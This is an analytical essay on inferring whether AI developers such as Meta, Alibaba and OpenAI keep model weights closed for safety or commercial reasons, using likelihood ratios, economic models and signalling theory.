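# Inferring why AI developers keep model weights closed from what they do and say

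## What closing a model means and what counts as a motive

Some companies that build large AI models publish them for anyone to download, as Meta did with its Llama series. Others, such as Anthropic, keep every copy themselves and sell access over the internet. Since 2024, several companies that used to publish their best models have begun to hold some of them back. They have cited the risk of misuse or business needs, and sometimes they have given no reason. Outsiders did not see these decisions being made, so they have to infer the motives from what the companies do and say in public, and they disagree about them.

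### What a developer gives away

A trained model consists of a very large set of numbers called weights. Training uses a great deal of computing to adjust these numbers until the model produces useful output. Anyone with the weights and enough hardware can run the model without asking its developer, and can also train it further on new examples, which is called fine-tuning. A model whose weights anyone can download is an open-weight model. It need not be open source, a stricter term that also covers the training code and information about the data. None of the sixteen notable open releases in Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) comes with the data recipe that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires.

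A closed model stays on computers that the developer controls. Customers reach it through the developer's own products or through an API (application programming interface), a paid connection that lets their software send requests and receive answers. *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers that favours open models, grants that this control measurably lowers risk. The developer can watch for malicious use, stop customers from fine-tuning the model to give it dangerous abilities and cut off people it does not want to serve. It can also correct a fault for every user at once, whereas the developer of an open model can only publish a correction and hope that people install it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) stresses this difference.

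A developer loses control of a model's weights once it publishes them. It can delete the file from the download site, but other people will have stored it or uploaded it elsewhere, and nobody can recall those copies. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) point out in *Beyond the Binary* that users can remove the safeguards inside the model by fine-tuning it at little cost, and that well-meaning users sometimes weaken them by accident. Licences offer limited protection. Meta's licence forbade military use, but users in China allegedly used its models for military purposes anyway.

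A company can release a closed model's weights later, but it can't take them back once others have downloaded them. This gives a cautious developer a reason to wait even when it thinks the model is probably safe. A purely commercial developer has the same reason to wait, because rivals who download the weights keep them too, so the fact that release is irreversible isn't enough to distinguish the two motives.

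Many arrangements lie between the extremes. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) places them along a line and marks the point where the developer loses operational control. According to news.at's Austrian report *Mistral Large 4*, the French developer Mistral offered a preview of its flagship model of that name through its API on 6 October 2026, then published the weights on 29 October, as it had promised, passing that point. It reserved a specialised variant for selected partners. Three weeks of API-only access with a promised end date is a delay, and it would be odd to look for a deep motive behind it.

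### Who has closed what

Closing a model means keeping its weights private when the same developer published the weights of comparable earlier models. By this definition, Anthropic has not closed any models, because it has never published the weights of its Claude models.

Meta, Alibaba, Mistral and Elon Musk's xAI are among the companies that moved towards a mixed portfolio of open and closed models. Meta launched Muse Spark in April 2026 only in its own apps and in a private preview for chosen partners (Kahn, 2026, *Meta unveils Muse Spark, its first AI model since hiring Alexandr Wang*). In October it published the weights of a version called Muse Spark Open, three days after unveiling stronger closed models (Anews, 2026, *Meta unveils new open AI model to rival Chinese competition*). Alibaba, whose Qwen models are the most downloaded open-weight family in the world, kept its flagship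 Qwen4-Max closed in November 2026 and promised smaller versions for download (The Straits Times, *Alibaba unveils new flagship AI model in riposte to US rivals*). Mistral has sold some models only through its API since 2024, and xAI published Grok-1 in March 2024 but launched Grok 2, 3 and 4 closed. OpenAI, by contrast, reached a mixed portfolio by returning to open weights. It released GPT-2 in stages in 2019 and had turned against open release by the time of GPT-4 in 2023 (*Selecting Language Models for Social Science*, 2026), then released the weights of two gpt-oss models in August 2025. The Chinese developer Moonshot AI did not move to a mixed portfolio and published the weights of its own flagship (TechNode, 2026, *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights*).

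How much a closed release needs explaining depends on which earlier models count as comparable. Stan (2026), in *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*, contrasts the new model with earlier Qwen flagships, which makes the decision a break with Alibaba's habit. But The Decoder's *Alibaba’s open-weight Qwen3.8-Max takes on long-horizon AI tasks* had described Qwen3.8-Max as the first Max model whose weights Alibaba would publish. Compared with earlier Max models, Alibaba returned to its habit of keeping weights closed after a single exception, and there is less to explain.

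### A motive is a reason that made a difference

Listing the reasons a company could have had for closing a model reveals little about why it did so. In a blog post about Muse Spark, the software engineer Addy Osmani wrote that competitive, safety and regulatory pressures all pushed Meta towards caution. He is probably right, but his remark doesn't show which of these pressures Meta would have acted on without the others.

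A reason for closing a model counts as a motive if, without it, the company would have decided otherwise or decided less readily. Safety is a motive if the company would not have closed the model had its own staff judged the weights harmless to publish. Commerce is a motive if the company would not have closed a model with no commercial value, meaning one that no customer would pay for and no rival could learn from.

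A made-up example shows why the definition should include readiness. Suppose a company expects that publishing a model would bring 50 units of goodwill and outside improvements, but also 60 units of lost revenue and 30 units of harm to others, which it cares about. It keeps the model closed because the drawbacks total 90. It would have done the same if it had judged the model harmless, since 60 is more than 50, but it would have published the model if it had been commercially worthless, since 30 is less than 50. The commercial reason therefore decided the case, and the safety reason only made the company harder to dissuade. If the harm were also 60 units, either reason would be enough alone. Removing either one would not change the decision, so a test that looked only at the decision would find no motive. Yet both reasons made a difference, because changing the company's mind would take more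 than 120 units of benefit with both reasons present and only a little over 60 with one.

The first question is what people in the company believed. A developer has a safety motive if it withholds a model because it thinks the model could help someone build a weapon, even if it is wrong about that. If a developer closes a dangerous model without considering the danger, its motive is not safety.

Fear of lawsuits is hard to classify. A commentator in AI Frontiers observes that closed developers can more easily live with uncertain liability rules, since they control who uses the model and how. A company that closes a model for this reason may have no wish to protect anybody, yet it would publish a model it judged harmless, because there would be nothing to sue over. By the first question, it has a safety motive. That classification works for most predictions, since this company too will become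 more willing to publish when the danger falls. But it will also become more willing if a new law shields it from suits while the danger stays the same, and a company that minded the harm itself would not.

### Whose motive, in a company of thousands?

One may object that a company has no motive because it has no single mind. Executives, lawyers, safety evaluators and sales staff want different things, and may support closing the same model for different reasons. Meta's Muse Spark followed a reorganisation in which, according to Kahn, the company paid $14.3 billion for a stake in Scale AI and made Scale's co-founder, Alexandr Wang, chief AI officer. Wang, Mark Zuckerberg and the evaluators are unlikely to have all reasoned alike.

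The objection is right that people in a company can want different things, but both questions are about what the company's decision process would have produced from a different input, not what any one person wanted. We can answer them by keeping the same people, powers and disagreements, changing the safety finding from "dangerous" to "harmless", and considering whether the outcome changes. If the evaluators sincerely argue against publication but the chief executive has already decided to sell access to the model and not publish it, their concern is not a motive for the closure, because the model would have stayed closed without it. But if a company rule lets the evaluators block any release above a certain risk, and they block one, safety is the motive even if no executive cares about misuse.

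Sometimes the factions within a developer were so evenly balanced that the best available answer about its motive is a probability. That answer also applies only to the people and rules in place at the time, so a forecast based on one leadership's decisions becomes less reliable when another takes over.

### What a motive predicts

People outside the company care about its motive mainly because they want to know what it will do next. Anyone who builds on an open-weight model depends to some extent on its successor. According to *Project Greenhouse* (2026), a paper on fully open search systems, an organisation that keeps adapting one developer's successive models reaches a "dead end" if the releases stop. In *Open AI in the Wild*, Lee, Howison and colleagues (2026) analysed discussions on r/LocalLLaMA, a forum for people who run models on their own machines, and found that members' reasons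 for choosing open models included resistance to unstable platforms. Developers do not always tell these users what they plan to do. When Meta released Muse Spark 1.3 in September 2026, it would not say whether it would publish the weights, according to Constantin (2026) in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*.

If a company kept a model closed because of the danger, it should become more willing to publish the weights as the danger falls. Better safeguards can reduce the danger. *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed* (Lambert, 2026) quotes Meta's description of Muse Spark Open, which mentions additional safety training to make the model more robust against misuse. A release also adds less danger when others have already published something as capable. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b, it tested the model on practical know-how relevant to biological weapons.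 The model came within 1.2 percentage points of OpenAI's best closed model, and open models from DeepSeek and Moonshot performed comparably. A company with a purely commercial motive has no reason to respond to either change. It will publish weights again when doing so helps its business, for instance once the model has stopped selling or when the company needs outside developers to adopt its tools.

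A company's motive for closing a model also predicts what it will do when a safeguard becomes expensive. A company worried about misuse and one seeking revenue behave alike as long as secrecy both protects the public and earns money. They behave differently when a filter starts turning away paying customers, or when a large client wants to fine-tune the model in ways that would loosen its restrictions. The first company then has a reason to keep the restrictions and lose the sale, while the second has a reason to loosen them. A government that relies on voluntary restraint needs to know which kind of company it is dealing with.

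### Can a closure be right whatever its motive?

A developer's motive does not determine whether closing a model is justified. If publishing the weights would be dangerous, closing the model is right even if the developer acted out of greed, and if the danger is imaginary, sincere fear does not make it real. Much of the policy debate therefore sets motive aside and focuses on the burden of proof. A commentator in AI Frontiers wants the law to permit powerful open models by default and restrict them only where the risk is unacceptable and no less burdensome remedy exists. Özcan and colleagues want developers to open advanced models only on credible evidence that they can mitigate the risks.

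Applying either standard takes evidence about the danger, though, and the developer holds much of it. Özcan and colleagues complain that Meta published its most advanced models of the time without any public assessment against its own safety framework, and that outsiders cannot verify whether such frameworks work or whether companies follow them. If a company publishes its tests in enough detail, readers can judge the danger for themselves and ignore the motive. If it only asserts that a model is dangerous, its motive affects how far readers should believe it. The objection is still useful against the opposite error of treating proof that a company closed a model for money as proof that the model was safe to publish.

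### How much an observation counts

No outsider can rerun a company's decision with one reason removed. The evidence is indirect, and it needs some measure of strength. The likelihood ratio supplies one: it is the probability of an observation under one explanation divided by its probability under the other. Suppose a company does something that it would do with probability 0.8 if safety explained the closure and with probability 0.4 if commerce did. The ratio is 0.8 / 0.4 = 2. To update, one multiplies the odds held beforehand by the ratio:

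odds after = odds before × likelihood ratio

The observation doubles the odds in favour of safety. Someone who thought the safety and commercial explanations equally likely moves from odds of 1 to 1 to odds of 2 to 1, or from 50% to about 67%. A sceptic who began at 1 to 3 moves to 2 to 3, or from 25% to 40%, and still thinks commerce more likely.

An observation that is equally probable under both explanations has a ratio of 1 and doesn't favour either. This holds even if the probability is 0.95 under each, so a company can behave exactly as one explanation predicts without providing evidence for it. Alibaba announced with Qwen4-Max that it had removed training data aimed at attack skills, as Stan reports. A company that closed its model for safety reasons would very likely do that. But Moonshot had also cut hacking data from Kimi K3.1 Pro, according to Constantin (2026) in *Moonshot releases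 Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, and then published the weights. Both companies acted after a run of security incidents that had raised worries about open models. A developer with purely commercial reasons for secrecy would probably have cleaned its data that autumn too, so the announcement is some evidence of Alibaba's attitude to hacking but little evidence of why it kept the weights closed.

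The probabilities are estimates, and two careful people may choose different ones. Asking how many out of ten companies with a given motive would have done the same makes it clearer what they disagree about. The arithmetic also assumes that the two explanations can't both be true. A company can close a model for both reasons, as in the ledger above, so mixed motives need to be counted as separate explanations before anyone multiplies.

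## Writing down the rival explanations and what each predicts

Safety and commerce give four possible explanations for keeping weights closed if mixed motives are counted separately. People who argue about a company's "real" reason tend to consider only two of them, safety alone and commerce alone.

### Four ways for two reasons to combine

The table below uses the ledger from the made-up example, where publishing brings 50 units of benefit and the company keeps a model closed whenever lost revenue and harm together exceed 50. Each row is a company that closes its model. The last two columns show what it would have done without one of those two reasons.

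| Explanation | Lost revenue | Harm | If the model were harmless | If it were commercially worthless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety alone sufficed | 30 | 60 | Publishes | Stays closed |
| Commerce alone sufficed | 60 | 30 | Stays closed | Publishes |
| Either would have sufficed | 60 | 60 | Stays closed | Stays closed |
| Both were needed | 30 | 30 | Publishes | Publishes |

We need both of the last two columns to tell the four explanations apart. If we learn only that a company publishes the models it considers harmless, we can rule out commerce alone and the case where either reason would have been enough. But a company would publish those models whether it acted on safety alone or needed both reasons to keep a model closed. To distinguish these two cases, we need to know whether it publishes dangerous models that nobody would pay for.

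If either the danger or the revenue would have been enough on its own for the company to close the model, a government could pay for perfect safeguards and the company would still not release the weights. If the company needed both reasons, a modest weakening of either would lead it to release them. Defenders who cite the danger and critics who cite the revenue would then both be right, because the company would not have closed the model for one reason alone.

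The sums assume that a company weighs harm against revenue. If it instead follows a rule against releasing any model above a certain level of risk, safety concerns alone are enough to keep every such model closed, and the only open question is whether commercial reasons alone would have been enough too.

### What a commercial motive can consist of

"Commerce" covers several worries that lead to different behaviour. The simplest is losing revenue from selling access. Any firm with servers can host a published model, and competition among these hosts pushes the price of access towards the cost of computing, according to the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models*. CNA's *Meta releases open-weight Muse Spark model for coding, agentic tasks* notes that running open weights at scale can take substantial computing resources and expertise, so some customers will keep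 paying the developer. But the developer can no longer charge much more than other hosts. A developer with this worry has little to lose by publishing a model that customers no longer pay for.

A developer may instead want to hide its methods, which weights give away. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) puts the model's size at 816 billion parameters (individual weights), of which 42 billion are active at a time. Meta gave up little by stating this, because anyone who downloads the file can count them. Arab48's *ميتا تتيح "ميوز سبارك" للتنزيل والتشغيل المحلي* (2026), citing the model-sharing site Hugging Face, adds that each specialised layer uses 8 out of 256 "experts", sub-networks that each handle part of the work. Rivals can copy design choices like these. If a developer closes a model to protect them, we would expect it to keep the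 model's size and architecture secret too, even after the model has stopped selling, for as long as its newer models rely on the same methods.

Developers may also keep weights closed to prevent distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs. Nolan (2026), in *Meta embraces open-source AI models again*, reports that Meta trained its small Muse Glimmer models this way from the larger Muse Spark, so a strong model's outputs are clearly useful for training. Closing the weights gives only partial protection. The Manhattan Institute describes Chinese labs using fraudulent accounts to distil closed American models, and cites a September 2026 warning from US agencies about "industrial-scale" distillation. Still, a developer can cancel a suspicious account, but it can't take back downloaded weights. If a developer keeps its weights closed because it fears distillation, it should also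 watch its API for distillation and block it. This motive should mostly disappear once an equally good model is free to download, because others could distil that one instead.

Scarce computing power is the weakest of these reasons for keeping weights private, because users of published weights run the model on their own machines, which saves the developer computing. In *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation*, by Qiu, Laufer and colleagues (2025), the developer's hosting costs fall as openness rises. So if a company is short of computing and sells a model through its API but refuses to publish the weights, it must have some other reason for refusing. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, and most expected companies to reserve models that can speed up AI research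 for internal or government use. Competitive advantage came up as a reason in 12 transcripts, limited computing in 10, and worry about capabilities spreading, including through distillation, in 6. One participant reckoned that $100,000 of computing might replace $1 million of researchers' salaries. These are guesses about what companies would do, and they concern withholding a model from customers altogether, not just keeping its weights private.

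### Lawsuits, embarrassment, governments and inertia

Other reasons fit neither heading well, and each predicts a different pattern. According to AI Frontiers, several US states have tried to make developers liable for what third parties do with their models, and many of the proposals exempt models that cost little or took little computing to train. A developer that fears lawsuits would be expected to publish models just under the exemption limit and close those just above it, even if the two are about equally dangerous. Law can also push towards openness. Qiu and colleagues point out that the EU's AI Act exempts open-source models from some disclosure duties, though not if the developer charges for them.

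If a company keeps weights closed because it is embarrassed by a model's quality, we would expect it to shelve the model. In August 2025 AI Frontiers noted that Meta had delayed Llama Behemoth, its largest open model, and disappointing results could explain a delay like that. But embarrassment wouldn't lead a company to sell access to a model while keeping the weights private, because paying customers can measure its quality about as well as people who download it.

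Government pressure on AI developers has changed over time. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) reports that the Biden administration asked AI firms in 2023 to secure their model weights. In August 2026 the Trump administration told developers that it would not put open-weight models through its voluntary safety tests, according to two people whom Reuters cites in The Straits Times' *Meta launches new AI model as CEO Mark Zuckerberg champions open-weight push* (2026). If government pressure explains a closure, developers under the same government should close their weights at about the same time and return to open releases when the government reverses its position.

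Finally, a company may have no real reason for keeping a model's weights closed. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) lists reasons why companies leave safety research unpublished. Publication might help competitors or foreign governments, but staff may also just not want to do the work of writing a paper. Publishing weights takes work too, such as documentation, licensing and tests. A company may never have decided whether to release the weights of an old model that nobody has asked about.

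### When giving a model away pays

A commercial explanation for why a company closed its model weights must also explain why it published earlier models. In *Some Simple Economics of Open Source* (2002), Josh Lerner and Jean Tirole argued that a software company gains by releasing code when the release raises its profit on a complementary product by more than it loses on the code. The incentive is strongest for a company that is too small to compete in the market for the code, or that lags behind the leader, because it has little revenue there to give up.

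Meta's Llama years fit this account. Meta earned its money from other businesses, and Mark Zuckerberg argued that open release improved its models without making its products less distinctive, since turning a model into a product still takes a lot of work. But in 2024, The Decoder reported, he acknowledged that Meta would have to weigh the economics carefully if the model itself became the product. Lerner and Tirole's account also fits Meta's partial return to open weights in August 2026. Nolan suggests that Meta was trying to regain momentum after its models fell short of OpenAI's and Anthropic's, and a lagging company has less to lose by opening its weights.

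Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Economics of AI Foundation Models*, ask how open a developer should be when it expects a competitor. In their model a developer sells access to a deployer, a firm that adapts the model for an application. Openness makes this adaptation cheaper, so the deployer uses the model more. But some of what the developer discloses, such as configurations and tools, also makes it cheaper to adapt a rival's model when one arrives in the second period. Pulling the other way, the deployer gains know-how through use that helps only with the original developer's models. If *k* is the strength of this learning, *Q* the amount of first-period use and *η* the developer's first-period openness, the deployer stays when

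*kQ* ≥ *η*

That is, the know-how tied to the original model must at least match the help that the model's openness gives the rival. The developer therefore has three strategies worth considering, which Xu and colleagues call Harvest, Defend and Dominate. In Harvest, it charges a high fee, opens fully and lets the customer go later. In Defend, it keeps the high fee and restricts openness to hold on to the customer. In Dominate, it cuts the fee so that heavier use builds enough know-how to keep the customer despite greater openness.

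Putting numbers in shows how sharply the best choice can move. In one of their illustrations, openness can go up to 1.5 and the fee is either 2.5 or 0.5. With those values their formulas give the following:

| Strength of learning (*k*) | Most profitable strategy | Openness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | Harvest | 1.50 |
| 0.20 | Defend | 0.33 |
| 0.25 | Dominate | 1.29 |

In the model, the developer closes most of the way and then reopens, even though the equations include no safety risk. So when a company reopens, we can't conclude that it had been worried about safety and has stopped worrying. The model is a limited guide to real companies because its definition of openness includes documentation and tools as well as weights, and because it assumes that the competing AI models are about equally capable. Xu and colleagues also warn that prices and usage figures don't show which strategy a company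 is following, since differences in capability, complementary products and marketing can produce similar patterns.

### A stronger model is more dangerous and worth more

Safety and commercial motives are hard to tell apart mainly because both strengthen as models become more capable. A model that writes better code can help criminals find more security holes, and it also earns more from legitimate customers. Both explanations therefore predict that a company will publish the weights of its weak models and keep those of its strong ones closed, so seeing this pattern gives a likelihood ratio close to 1.

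The equations of Qiu and colleagues show the commercial half of this. Suppose a developer must choose between full openness and near-total closure of a model with performance *α*. If it publishes, outsiders improve the model by a fixed amount and the developer gets only reputation, worth a fraction *ε* of the final performance. It also bears a release cost equal to *α*. If it keeps the model closed, it takes a share *δ* of the revenue and pays hosting costs of *c* per unit of performance. Without regulation, the payoffs are

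open: *ε*(1 − *c*)/2 − (1 − *ε*)*α*

closed: (*δ* − *c*)*α*

Take *ε* = 0.3, *δ* = 0.5 and *c* = 0.1. A weak model with *α* = 0.1 yields a payoff of 0.065 if open and 0.04 if closed, so the developer publishes it. A strong model with *α* = 1 yields −0.565 if open and 0.4 if closed, so the developer keeps it closed. This simplifies their game, in which the developer can also choose partial openness and bargains over its share. They reach the same general result, that developers prefer to keep models closed as performance rises, even when openness brings a good reputation.

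Their release cost, however, covers "safety risk management for open models" as well as documentation. The strong model is therefore expensive to publish in these equations partly because of the danger it poses. Even equations built to study economic incentives mix the two explanations in one term.

Zuckerberg named both conditions in advance. Besides his 2024 remark about the model becoming the product, he said on a podcast that year that a significant change in capabilities might make open release unsafe, according to Fortune (2025). A sufficiently strong model would meet both conditions, so we would expect Meta to close Muse Spark, as it did in April 2026, whichever condition it was acting on.

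Other companies' choices are just as ambiguous. According to AI Frontiers, OpenAI approved the release of gpt-oss partly because the model was behind the frontier, including OpenAI's own GPT-5, which came out two days later. The commentary describes an unspoken consensus among developers to release the weights of models behind the frontier and withhold those of models at it. Both safety and commercial motives predict this pattern, because a trailing model adds less danger and takes fewer customers from the flagship.

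### What each explanation predicts

To tell the two explanations apart, one has to find models that are dangerous but have little commercial value, or the reverse, or cases where danger and commercial value change at different times. The table gives the predictions for a company acting on safety alone and for one acting on commerce alone.

| Observation | Safety explanation | Commercial explanation | Does it discriminate? |
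|---|---|---|---|
| A harmless but valuable model | Published | Kept closed | Yes |
| A dangerous model with little market | Kept closed | Published, or neglected | Yes |
| A rival publishes an equivalent | More willing to publish | More willing to publish, since the price falls | **No** |
| The model grows obsolete | More willing to publish | More willing to publish, unless it still reveals methods | **No**, unless it stays closed |
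| Harmless details such as model size | Disclosed | Secret, if the company is hiding methods | Weakly |
| The company's weaker models | Published | Closed if they sell, published if they don't | **No**, unless they are closed |
| The delay before open release | Follows the best open model elsewhere | Follows the company's own flagship | Yes |

The top two rows are the two tests from the table of motive structures, and together they would distinguish all four structures. General-purpose models rarely allow these tests, because the same model has both harmless and dangerous skills. Specialised models are better test cases. If a company closes a speech transcription model, it probably isn't worried about large-scale misuse. Profit is an unlikely motive for withholding a virus-design model that has almost no customers.

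A rival's release of an equivalent open model is a poor test of whether a company stays closed for safety or commercial reasons, because it weakens both. It reduces the danger that the company's own release would add. It also threatens the company's sales, which leaves less revenue to protect by staying closed. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* cites evidence from one marketplace where the balance between open and closed models shifts with their relative prices and capabilities, which suggests that they compete for the same customers.

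Obsolescence has a similar effect, so publishing an old model is weak evidence of why the company closed it. Keeping it closed is stronger evidence. The Manhattan Institute reports that the leading American labs do not open even their older models, partly for fear of distillation. If better models are already free to download, inertia or a wish to hide methods explains this better than danger or lost sales. Safety could still be a reason, because the developer of a closed model can rely on filters around its API, which do not come with the weights. Meta gave a similar reason for Muse Spark Open's extra safety training, according to Mint's *Meta wants to challenge China's AI dominance* (2026). A cautious company might decide that an obsolete model isn't worth that expense.

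Secrecy about a model's size suggests that a company is guarding something from its rivals, but it is only weak evidence that the company closed the weights for commercial reasons, because a company that closed them for safety may have trade secrets too. If nine in ten commercially motivated companies would hide the size of a closed model, and six in ten safety-motivated ones would, the likelihood ratio for safety over commerce is 0.6 / 0.9, or about 0.67. Someone who began at 50% for safety would move to 40%.

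Keeping weak models closed as well as strong ones is evidence against the danger explanation, which gives no reason to keep a weak model private. Publishing weak models does not help distinguish the explanations, because a company that wants to attract developers to its products also has good reason to give away models that few people would buy.

### Working through the delay before open release

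If a company keeps a model closed for safety, the timing of any release should depend on what other people have published. A company that wants to sell access should instead wait until it has a stronger successor on sale, because paying customers will move to the new model and releasing the old one will lose little revenue. Both explanations predict a delayed release, so the evidence to check is whether the release follows other people's publications or the company's own product launch.

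Suppose we find ten companies of each kind, each with a comparable closed model, and ask how many would publish it within three months. We invented the counts, but we have reasons for them.

| Situation | Safety-motivated companies that publish | Commercially motivated companies that publish | Likelihood ratio for safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own successor on sale, no open equivalent elsewhere | 1 in 10 | 4 in 10 | 0.25 |
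| Open equivalent elsewhere, no successor yet | 5 in 10 | 3 in 10 | 1.67 |
| Both | 6 in 10 | 6 in 10 | 1 |

In the top row, the danger hasn't changed. One safety-motivated company publishes its weights anyway, perhaps because it has found a better safeguard. Four commercial companies publish because they want goodwill and have little left to lose, while the other commercial companies are still protecting their methods. In the middle row, most commercial companies keep their weights closed because customers still pay for convenience or support. In the bottom row, the event that both kinds of company were waiting for has happened.

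If a company publishes its weights in the top situation, someone who began at even odds should lower the probability of the safety explanation to 20%. If it publishes in the middle situation, the same person should raise it to about 63%. The second change is smaller because a free competitor would also push a company with commercial motives to publish.

The Manhattan Institute cites the UK AI Security Institute's finding that the best open Chinese models trail the closed frontier on cyber tasks by 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 in 2025. If worry about hacking alone kept a frontier model closed, its developer should become willing to publish the weights after roughly that long, when open models have caught up, and sooner in 2026 than in 2025. The delay might be different for worry about biological weapons. If a company replaces its flagship every five months, the hacking and commercial explanations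 predict nearly the same date, so companies with much faster or slower product cycles are more useful to study.

Meta's recent announcement shows how hard it is to find clean cases. On 10 August 2026, Nolan reports, Meta said it planned to publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, then its most advanced model on the market. By then Moonshot's Kimi K3, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max and DeepSeek's V4-Flash rivalled the top American systems, according to The Straits Times. The plan therefore belongs in the middle row and gives some support to safety as the reason for the earlier closure. But the figure of three commercial companies in ten assumed that they had customers to lose. Meta was behind its main American competitors, which gave it a stronger reason to give its model away. If we raise the three to five, the ratio falls to 1 and the support disappears.

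Meta released the weights 66 days later, on 15 October. Arab48 reports that by then Meta was also offering its stronger Muse Wonder models, which remain available only through its API, so the release belongs in the bottom row. The wait doesn't distinguish the explanations either, because a careful company would need time for the extra safety training, and a commercial one would want better models on sale before it gave the old one away.

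Muse Wonder could provide a better test. If Meta publishes the model's weights soon after launching a successor, while open models elsewhere are still clearly weaker, that would count against safety as the reason Meta kept it closed. If Meta launches the successor but waits to publish Muse Wonder's weights until open models elsewhere have caught up, that would support the safety explanation.

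## Weighing statements and acts by what they cost the company

When a company closes a model, the earliest evidence about its motive is usually its own explanation. A company can claim to fear misuse whether or not it does, so the claim alone should change the odds very little. Outsiders learn more by asking what a company without that motive would have lost by saying or doing the same thing. If it would have lost nothing, companies with and without the motive could both have done it, and the likelihood ratio stays close to 1.

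### What a free statement can convey

Economists call a statement cheap talk if the speaker faces the same consequences whether it is true or false. A company that keeps a model closed to protect its revenue can write a blog post about misuse as easily as one that worries about misuse. Statements to investors are stronger evidence because a false one can lead to a lawsuit, and so are internal documents because staff have less reason to misrepresent their motives in them.

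Cheap talk can still carry some information. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel worked out how much in *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982). In their model, a sender who knows the facts sends a free message to a receiver, who then chooses an action that affects them both. Both want the action to fit the facts, but the sender prefers a somewhat higher action than the receiver does, by an amount called the sender's bias, *b*.

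Suppose a developer knows how dangerous its model is on a scale from 0 to 1, while the public thinks every level equally likely. The public decides how much secrecy to tolerate and wants its tolerance to equal the danger. The developer wants the tolerance to be higher than the danger by an amount *b*. The public can't trust an exact figure, because the developer would exaggerate. But if *b* is 0.1, the developer can honestly say "harmless" when the danger is below 0.3 and "dangerous" when it is above. The public then sets its tolerance to the average danger in that range, which is 0.15 or 0.65. If the danger is exactly 0.3, the developer wants a tolerance of 0.4 and has no preference between the two messages, because both responses miss by 0.25. At any other level of danger, it does better by telling the truth. Once *b* reaches 0.25, the developer would rather say "dangerous" however dangerous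 the model is, so the public learns nothing.

In the example, "harmless" narrows the danger to a range 0.3 wide, but "dangerous" leaves a range of 0.7, so a statement that goes against the speaker's bias is more informative. A company that says it closed a model for business reasons is probably telling the truth, because it has given up a more flattering excuse. But the bias can depend on the audience. A developer that sells access to a closed model wants regulators to think the weights are dangerous and customers to think the product is safe.

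### When an act separates two kinds of company

Michael Spence showed in *Job Market Signaling* (1973) how an act can convey what a free statement can't. In his simplest example, able workers are worth 2 to an employer and other workers 1, but employers can't tell them apart. Each unit of education takes effort equivalent to 1 in wages for a less able worker and 1/2 for an able one. Suppose employers pay 2 to anyone with at least *y* units of education and 1 to everyone else. Qualifying raises any worker's wage by 1, but takes effort worth *y* for a less able worker and *y*/2 for an able one. If *y* is between 1 and 2, only able workers gain by qualifying, so employers can identify them even if the courses teach nothing useful.

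The same reasoning applies to a company that wants the public to believe it cares about safety. An act separates sincere companies from insincere ones if

cost to a sincere company < value of being believed < cost to an insincere company

Suppose a company gains 100 if people believe it closed its weights for safety. A commercial company earns 50 in extra sales by closing them, so it would do so even if nobody believed that explanation. A safety-minded company would close them too, so closing the weights doesn't show which kind of company it is. Refusing to sell API access as well would show it, because a commercial company would lose 300 in sales, three times what it would gain by being believed. A safety-minded company would also lose 300, but it values the harm avoided at 250, so its net loss of 50 is less than the 100 it gains by being believed.

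How well an act reveals a company's motive depends on how much a company without that motive would have given up by doing the same thing. Observers tend to ask instead how much the company itself gave up. Yoder (2026), in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*, makes this point about states that try to convince each other of their good intentions. He argues that an honest sender need not lose anything by sending a credible signal, but a dishonest one would have to. If the safety-minded company valued the avoided harm at 400, it would be better off refusing to sell even if nobody noticed, and its refusal would still be good evidence.

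A company may also care about safety without sending the signal. One that valued the harm at 150 would face a net cost of 150 and keep selling. In the example, refusing to sell identifies only companies that value the harm at more than 200, so continuing to sell does not show that a company is indifferent. Yoder thinks this is a general problem with reassurance, because the available signals are often expensive even for senders with good intentions.

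The value of being believed matters as much as the costs do.

| Value of being believed | Commercial company (would lose 300) | Safety-minded company (would lose a net 50) | What a refusal to sell would prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | Sells | Sells | Neither company refuses |
| 100 | Sells | Refuses | Concern about safety |
| 350 | Refuses | Refuses | Nothing |

A company facing a hostile government or a public scandal may be in the bottom row, where outsiders can learn nothing from an act that was good evidence a year earlier. Outsiders don't know the real figures, so in practice the condition helps them estimate a likelihood ratio. If seven in ten safety-minded companies would refuse to sell in a given situation and one in ten commercial companies would, the ratio is 7, and someone who thought a company was 50% likely to be safety-minded should raise that to about 88% after seeing it refuse.

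### Four ways of paying for a signal

*Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek, 2020) sorts signals into four types by whether the sender bears the cost now or later, and by whether the cost depends on what the sender does afterwards. *Decoding Intentions* (2023), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), applies these types to AI. The examples below are CSET's, and the last column applies the separation condition to them.

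| Mechanism | When the company pays | Example from AI | When a commercial company would do it too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later, and only if it breaks its word | A public commitment to test and evaluate models | Nobody checks, or breaking the promise is cheap |
| Sunk costs | Now, whatever happens | A large investment in testing facilities | The tests also improve the product |
| Installment costs | Later, whatever happens | Continued verification of AI systems | The payments are small, or it can stop them early |
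| Reducible costs | Now, but it can recover the money, depending on what it does | An investment in more interpretable models | Customers will pay for interpretability |

One act can combine several of these kinds of cost. Quek's example is a nuclear base in an allied country, where construction is a sunk cost and maintenance is an installment cost. A company that sets up a testing department has paid for the equipment and must keep paying the staff.

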